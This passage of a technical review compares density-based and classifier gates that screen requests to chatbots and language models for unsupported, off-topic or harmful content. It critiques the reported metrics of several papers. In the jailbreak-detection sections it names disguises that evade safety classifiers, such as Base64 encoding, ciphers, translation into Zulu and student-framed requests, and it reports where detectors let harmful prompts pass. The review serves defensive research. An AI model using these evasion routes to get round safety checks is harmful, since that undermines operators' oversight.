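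Improving the density model can make detection worse. In one example, familiar data is centred on 0 and unfamiliar data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density model that fits the familiar data best is centred on 0, but its AUROC as a detector is only 85.5% because it wrongly flags large negative values as unfamiliar. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data very badly, but it ranks the points from left to right, which is the best possible order and gives an AUROC of 92.1%.

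The researchers found the same conflict in real image features. They started with a Gaussian for each class and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one. The fit got worse and detection got steadily better, which confirms that a good fit is no evidence of good detection. The advantage of Euclidean distance doesn't carry over to dialogue, because Podolskiy and colleagues found that it did far worse than Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned RoBERTa.

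Their analysis of the Mahalanobis distance is more relevant. They divided its errors into those caused by features that don't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images and those caused by irrelevant features that drown out the useful ones. To measure the first kind of error, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on their hardest dataset with their largest network. To measure the second, they kept only the principal components that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset, which raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The best components for one dataset made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them from familiar data alone.

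The usual reply is that better features will solve the problem. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) tested this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by fitting a powerful density model to an image classifier's features instead of to pixels. The detector was competitive with the best existing ones. Its AUROC was 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and 73.1% with the two swapped.

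Järve and colleagues also proved that density gives the best possible ranking if unfamiliar data is spread evenly over the feature space. The numerator in the ratio above is then constant, so only p(x | ID) affects the order. An even spread might be a tolerable approximation for requests about otters, football and car insurance. Near misses break the assumption because they cluster where supported requests are common, so the numerator is high where the detector's scores imply it is low.

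Better features partly solve this problem for sentence embeddings. Fine-tuning on intents makes unrelated requests stand out, but it doesn't train the encoder to preserve a distinction that no supported intent requires. An encoder that also learned from examples of "read my texts" and "unfreeze my card" might preserve it, but the detector would then no longer be one-class.

### A flag only has to correlate with failure

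A team running an assistant can accept most of this criticism and still use the detector. The team needs a flag that is raised more often when the system is about to fail, not the true probability that a request comes from another distribution. In the example of 10,000 requests, 5% of all requests were unsupported, compared with 37.5% of the flagged ones. That flag is too unreliable for refusing requests outright, but it is useful for deciding when to ask a clarifying question or run a check with a slower model.

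This defence is an empirical claim that holds only in some settings. It holds for unrelated requests, which fine-tuned detectors catch reliably. It fails for the business reviews, where density was low but accuracy did not drop. The correlation between low density and lack of support is weak or absent for near misses and for harmful prompts written in ordinary language. A benchmark score measures this correlation only for the mix of requests in that benchmark, so a high score on CLINC150 is a poor predictor of how well a detector will work for a bank whose customers mostly ask for banking services it doesn't offer.

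The two kinds of error also need different remedies. If the team adds slang and other missing wordings to the fitting data, so that 400 of the 500 oddly worded supported requests become familiar, the detector flags 400 requests instead of 800 and its precision doubles to 75%. It still fails to flag the 200 near misses. Catching those requires information about what the system can do, which can come from labelled near misses or from checking the request against the system's list of functions.

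## Density detectors in front of large language models

An assistant built on a large language model can respond to almost any request. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the toll-road company Transurban moved to such an assistant from customer-service software with fixed menus, which limited customers to the options the developers had planned for. The new assistant looks up support documents and uses a language model to write the reply, but it could also write a poem about otters or explain how to drive through a toll point without paying.

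The operator's policy limits what an assistant built on a large language model may do, so "out of scope" here means "not permitted". The detector filters requests before they reach the model. A policy may exclude certain topics, harmful requests or a kind of answer, such as financial advice from a bank's chatbot. But a forbidden question can be as common and as plainly worded as a permitted one, so low density is no better a guide to whether a request is permitted than to whether a system supports it.

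### Typicality as a safety test

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious attempt to screen prompts by density. They argue that a defender can't list every harmful prompt and should instead model safe ones and flag whatever is atypical. Their detector uses about 40,000 safe prompts and three sentence encoders, without fine-tuning them. It scales each embedding to length 1 and computes four features per encoder.

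Two of the features compare the new prompt with the safe ones. The method draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour.

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of safe prompts.

For the other two, the method draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same test batch.

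- Recall is the share of safe prompts inside this ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the ball contains any safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Ganguly and colleagues compute four features with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. They fit either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to these numbers, using only safe prompts. The density model therefore describes how a prompt relates to its neighbours and does not take the embedding itself as input.

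The table gives AUROC for both versions. For comparison, it includes an ordinary Gaussian mixture fitted to embeddings and DuoGuard, a small classifier trained on harmful examples.

| Harmful text | Neighbour features, mixture | Neighbour features, one-class | Ordinary mixture | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 98.9% | 99.4% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.5% | 96.8% | 62.5% | 87.9% |
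| AdvBench | 96.8% | 95.8% | 27.4% | 82.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 75.9% | 86.2% | 53.8% | 68.2% |
| BeaverTails | 72.8% | 60.8% | 25.2% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | 67.9% | 58.0% | 23.0% | 84.2% |

The neighbour features did very well on the first two datasets, which contain offensive tweets and online comments, but Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, beat them on CivilComments with 97.1%. DuoGuard did far better than the neighbour features on BeaverTails and XSTest, where many harmful prompts look like ordinary questions.

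The ordinary mixture did worse than guessing on three of the six datasets. Its AUROC on BeaverTails was 25.2%, meaning that it rated the harmful prompt as more typical than the safe one in about three out of four comparisons. The Mahalanobis distance also scored 25.2%, and a nearest-neighbour score only 22.1%. Reversing the ordinary mixture's decisions would give 77% on XSTest, better than either version of the new method, but would make it perform very poorly on OffensEval.

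A likely reason is that the safe data is broad, with open-ended instructions on many subjects. Short questions in plain English may well lie closer to the centre of this data than many of the safe examples do. Nalisnick and colleagues' image models failed in much the same way when the unfamiliar data was less spread out than the familiar data.

### What the error rates count

Ganguly and colleagues also report an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval. They define it as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the reverse, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector passes 95% of safe ones. On OR-Bench, which combines harmless prompts that sound harmful with some that are harmful, the mixture's figure is 22.17%. That is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, whereas no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage.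 In a test with 46 harmful prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which is two of the 46.

The figures therefore appear to be miss rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts. If so, the one-class version misses 2.0% of OffensEval, 87.6% of BeaverTails and 87.6% of XSTest.

Ganguly and colleagues claim, based on OR-Bench, that the method reduces needless refusals by 75%. But if every detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of the safe prompts, every detector refuses about 5% of them. The 75% reduction would then be in missed harmful prompts, which is useful but doesn't show that the method refuses fewer safe ones.

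Some of the competitors' figures are also hard to interpret. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, normally outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and Ganguly and colleagues turned each output into a fixed score. With so few possible scores, there may be no threshold that gives a rate close to 95%, in which case the measure jumps to 100%. When they instead used the probabilities behind Llama Guard's outputs, its figure on OffensEval fell from 100% to 70%.

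### Harm or source

The good results may come from detecting a text's source rather than its harmfulness. The safe data consists of instructions and questions to assistants, while OffensEval consists of tweets. A detector could separate the two by style and topic alone, as it could separate film reviews from newsgroup posts. The evaluation lacks a control set of polite tweets. If the detector flags those too, it has learned to recognize prompts to an assistant rather than harmful text.

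The near-perfect scores on specialist subjects have the same weakness. The detector, fitted to general prompts, reached an AUROC of at least 99.5% on harmful requests about code and 99.6% on those about human resources. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful requests share a consistent geometric pattern, but harmless questions about code or employment rules might well score as atypical too.

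They also tested HILL, an attack that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. Their detector, fitted to 1,250 safe prompts from a collection called Dolly, reached 98%. But the attack has only 46 prompts, all made by one method, and they are easier to distinguish from Dolly's prompts than from real chemistry students' questions.

Results vary in tests that use a single source. The HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs of replies, with the one people preferred marked in each. When the preferred replies were used as safe data and the rejected ones as harmful, every method scored close to 50%. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contain a lot of toxic text, including lists of profanities. That is a fair objection to the test, but their appendix lists HH-RLHF as one of four equal sources of the safe data for the main experiments, which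 is hard to reconcile with their statement that the safe data contains nothing harmful.

The results on OR-Bench are more encouraging. When fitted to 3,500 of its safe prompts and tested on other prompts from the same benchmark, the detector reached 91.1% with the mixture and 93.4% with the one-class version. Differences in the source of the prompts can explain less of this result, so the features probably carry some information about harm. DuoGuard reached 93.1% without any fitting to OR-Bench.

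On WildGuardMix, a collection with human labels, the two versions scored 86.2% and 88.8%. But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was either harmful or adversarial in form, so the detector was expected to flag even harmless requests written in the style of an attack. This favours a detector of unusual wording.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage have a separate problem, which is that a prompt's score depends on the other prompts in the test. Suppose k is 5 and a rude tweet is 0.8 from the nearest safe prompt. In a batch with thousands of similar tweets, its fifth-nearest neighbour might be 0.3 away, so the ball around it contains no safe prompt and coverage is 0. In a batch of ordinary requests, its fifth-nearest neighbour might be 0.9 away, so coverage is 1, even though the tweet and the safe data are the same.

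Recall also depends on the size of the batch. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the expected recall of a safe prompt is k/n in a batch of n safe prompts. With k = 5, this is 0.05% for a batch of 10,000 and 15.6% for a batch of 32. A density model fitted at one batch size would give wrong scores to prompts at another, and a single request has no batch.

The detector depends heavily on recall and coverage. When Ganguly and colleagues tested the features in pairs on four benchmarks, recall and coverage alone gave an FPR@95 of 0.1% to 4%, compared with 21% to 35% for precision and density alone. They conclude that each feature captures a different kind of deviation. Another explanation is that harmful prompts are easier to detect in a batch full of similar ones, which would seldom occur in an assistant's real traffic.

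An operator could compare each live request with a stored sample of recent traffic. The score would depend on how often similar attacks had already appeared in the sample, so the first few examples of a new attack, which the method is meant to stop, would be the hardest to catch.

The results also depended on the encoder. Replacing the usual small encoder with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered AUROC on OffensEval from 99.4% to 89.1% for the one-class version and from 98.9% to 82.7% for the mixture. An 8-billion-parameter encoder gave 90.1% and 83.8%.

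### Gating by domain inside the language model

Keeping an assistant to one subject is closer to the original task of spotting unsupported requests. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, do this with the language model's internal activity, using only in-domain text. They run each text through Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and pass the activity in every layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents it as a few active features out of about 16,000. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as financial transactions.

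The method averages each feature over the tokens, removes features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest in each layer. It then learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. If C(i, j) is the number of in-domain texts in which feature i is active in one layer and j in the next, and N(i) is the total of C(i, j) over all j, then

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

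where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. The anomaly score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Suppose feature i is active in 1,000 in-domain texts, each with ten active features in the next layer, so N(i) is 10,000. With α = 1 and D = 16,000, a pair that occurs in 800 of the texts adds 3.5 to the sum before averaging, and a pair that never occurs adds 10.2. Text from another domain gets a high score if it activates many unseen pairs.

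The table compares AUROC scores with those of a likelihood ratio between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on in-domain text. The news items fall into four categories, and each served in turn as the in-domain category.

| In-domain data, unfamiliar data | Feature transitions, 2B model | Feature transitions, 9B model | Likelihood ratio, 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, four other corpora | 92–99% | 95–99% | over 99% |
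| One news category, the other three | 88–98% | 81–90% | 73–82% |
| SNIPS | 97.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| ROSTD | 95.3% | 94.5% | 97.3% |
| CLINC150 | 73.9% | 83.6% | 86.6% |

The new method was clearly better only on news categories, where a domain is a broad subject such as business. On CLINC150 it scored far below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues got by fine-tuning an encoder on intent labels. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the 150 narrow intents share the same coarse features, so supported and unsupported requests follow similar paths through the layers. A gate like this could restrict a bank's assistant to banking, but probably not to the particular services the bank offers.

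The detector's advantage is that a developer can see why it accepted a text. Shaheen and Mendelson found that the technology articles a detector fitted to business news accepted most readily were mostly about earnings and markets. One reported a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. Even the transitions that added most to that report's anomaly score linked features for acquisitions and financial data. The benchmark counts accepting such an article as an error, but an operator who wanted only business questions would probably have let it through.

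### Catching disguised prompts

Yang and colleagues use the density detector more narrowly, to catch jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a classifier doesn't recognise it. They first train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They then flag a prompt if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two class means exceeds a threshold. A harmful request in plain English falls within the threshold, so the classifier has to catch it.

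A classifier alone can miss unsafe prompts that are encoded. In a test by Yang and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 72% of unsafe prompts in plain language but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

The distance detected 95.5% of 1,050 prompts disguised in ten ways, with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Yang and colleagues had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should have given a false alarm rate of 1%. A higher rate would be expected when the threshold is set on the same data used for fitting.

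The detector's training also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts, to push such text away from ordinary prompts, so it isn't one-class. The test was also fairly easy. Its attacks include ciphers, program code and translation into Zulu, which all look very different from English questions. The ordinary training prompts had fewer than 100 characters, while some of the attacks wrap the request in long instructions, so length alone may separate many of them. The detector might flag a harmless toll question in Zulu as an attack. A company whose customers write short questions in English could still reasonably send such messages for a second check.

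### Gates in deployed assistants

Published accounts of working assistants describe simpler gates. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions from three long specifications for European train control. Early users asked for protection against off-topic questions. The gate measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and each retrieved passage, then rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. A second check rejects the answer if its average similarity to the passages is below 0.5.

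This is a nearest-neighbour score with company documents in place of past requests. It needs no log of questions, and a new document extends the permitted range automatically. But the average can be a poor choice. If three passages have similarities of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.1, the average is 0.28 and the gate rejects the question, although one passage may contain the answer. A gate like this cannot distinguish a failed search from a forbidden question. Testers of the first release did see unnecessary refusals, and they noticed fewer problems with the gate after Russo and colleagues improved the retrieval and the prompt.

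The help desk of the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the structures of biological molecules, screens messages with a language model instead of a density detector. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to GPT-4.1 mini that sorts each message as on-topic or off-topic before the system searches its documents. The filter allows greetings and questions about depositing structures, validation reports and data formats, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. A written instruction can state this policy directly, whereas a density fitted to past questions might flag a question about a rare file format and accept a well-informed sales pitch from a microscope maker.

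Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) at JPMorgan Chase trained small classifiers for the same purpose. Their paper, *Fence*, covers a chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They took 250 real questions and had a language model write 250 off-topic ones. A second model tried to tell the real questions from the artificial ones, and its explanations helped make the next batch more realistic. The test set has 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic questions, all from real users. The last two columns of the table are approximate counts calculated from the published scores.

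| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic caught, of 46 | On-topic wrongly flagged, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained | 0.66 | 76% | 22 | 24 |
| Encoder with a classifier, trained | 0.54 | 73% | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 72% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B, prompted | 0.44 | 77% | 0 | 0 |

A gate that lets every question through would be right 77% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The trained Gemma model performed best, but it caught only about half of the off-topic questions, and more than half of the questions it flagged were on topic. GPT-5.2 caught almost none. It can certainly tell cash management from an unrelated subject such as football, so the off-topic questions must have been close to the permitted subject, or the prompt must have described the boundary badly. Another language model wrote that prompt, and Lakara and colleagues didn't refine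 it by hand. The results are also imprecise because there were only 46 off-topic questions.

### Embedding detectors against prompted language models

Rodrigues and Vas (2026) make the most useful direct comparison for dialogue in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*. They gave the list of CLINC150's intents to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and let it answer "out of scope". They compared it with a RoBERTa classifier trained on all the supported requests and 250 unsupported ones.

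| | RoBERTa classifier | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Supported requests wrongly flagged (calculated) | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Median delay | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Cost of 1,000 requests | No API fee | $0.25 |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is much better at recognising unsupported requests. Part of its lead comes from flagging more requests, both supported and unsupported. Its recall and F1 imply about 158 false alarms, compared with 11 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa would have caught more unsupported requests with a lower threshold for flagging.

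The comparison also leaves out density detectors. Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector missed 7.3% of CLINC150's unsupported requests with 5% false alarms, while Claude Haiku missed 14.4% with 3.5% false alarms. Because the false-alarm rates differ, these results don't show which method is better, but they don't suggest that the language model is far ahead. The density detector needed 15,000 labelled requests, whereas Claude Haiku needed only the list of intents.

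That list is the language model's main advantage. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and then tested it on the other half, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 0%, because it had no labels for the new intents. Claude Haiku scored about 94% on both halves. If a bank adds a function for unfreezing cards, its developers can add a line to the prompt, whereas a density detector would need examples of the new requests.

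Costs vary widely with the model and the length of the text. *FuDoBa* (2025) compared the price of processing 2,000 tokens using an OpenAI embedding model and using a range of language models that also wrote 100 tokens in reply. At April 2025 prices, the language models cost 2.3 to 575 times as much. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) found that the best language model and the best embedding model scored within 0.4 points of each other over a broad set of embedding tasks. It also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 1,431 times as much as a comparable embedding model.

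The total cost can still be small. The Protein Data Bank's American help desk received about 19,000 messages in 2025. At Rodrigues and Vas's price, checking all of them would cost less than $5. For an assistant that receives a million requests a day, the checks would cost $250 a day.

Low delay is often the stronger argument for embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a supervised classifier on sentence embeddings to detect unsafe prompts. Its logistic regression version had a median delay of 41 milliseconds, mostly from computing the embedding, but one request in a hundred took more than 326 milliseconds. Ganguly and colleagues' detector took 69 milliseconds to process a batch of eight texts on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 677 milliseconds for Llama Guard. DuoGuard, a trained classifier, took 41 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to prefer a one-class method over a small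 supervised one.

Guards that reason before they answer are slower still. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that generates 44 to 93 tokens a second, so 300 tokens of reasoning would take three to seven seconds. After being trained to reason only when necessary, the guard reasoned on roughly a third of the prompts, with little change in accuracy.

### Passing only some requests to the language model

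An operator can run a density detector first and send only the doubtful requests to a language model. If the detector forwards 10% of requests, the average delay added by a model like Claude Haiku falls from about 981 to 98 milliseconds, and the cost falls to $0.025 per 1,000 requests.

Zaera and colleagues trained the second model without any unsupported requests. The model receives the classifier's most likely intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope". For each training request, they add a second example that leaves the right intent off the list and is labeled "out of scope". For instance, a request to freeze a card might appear with only balance, transfer and loan as choices. The model learns to reject every intent on the list if none fits the request, as it must when an unsupported request closely resembles a supported one.

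A large language model can check only the requests that the density detector sends to it. The detector would send it oddly worded requests but accept unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, such as "unfreeze my card". Ganguly and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, using typicality to screen out obvious outliers and a reasoning model to judge cases near the boundary. But the ordinary mixture model rated BeaverTails' harmful prompts as more typical than most safe ones, so it would send the safe prompts for review and let the harmful ones pass. To catch such requests, the operator also has to send some familiar-looking traffic to the language model, especially requests that would trigger an action such as moving money.
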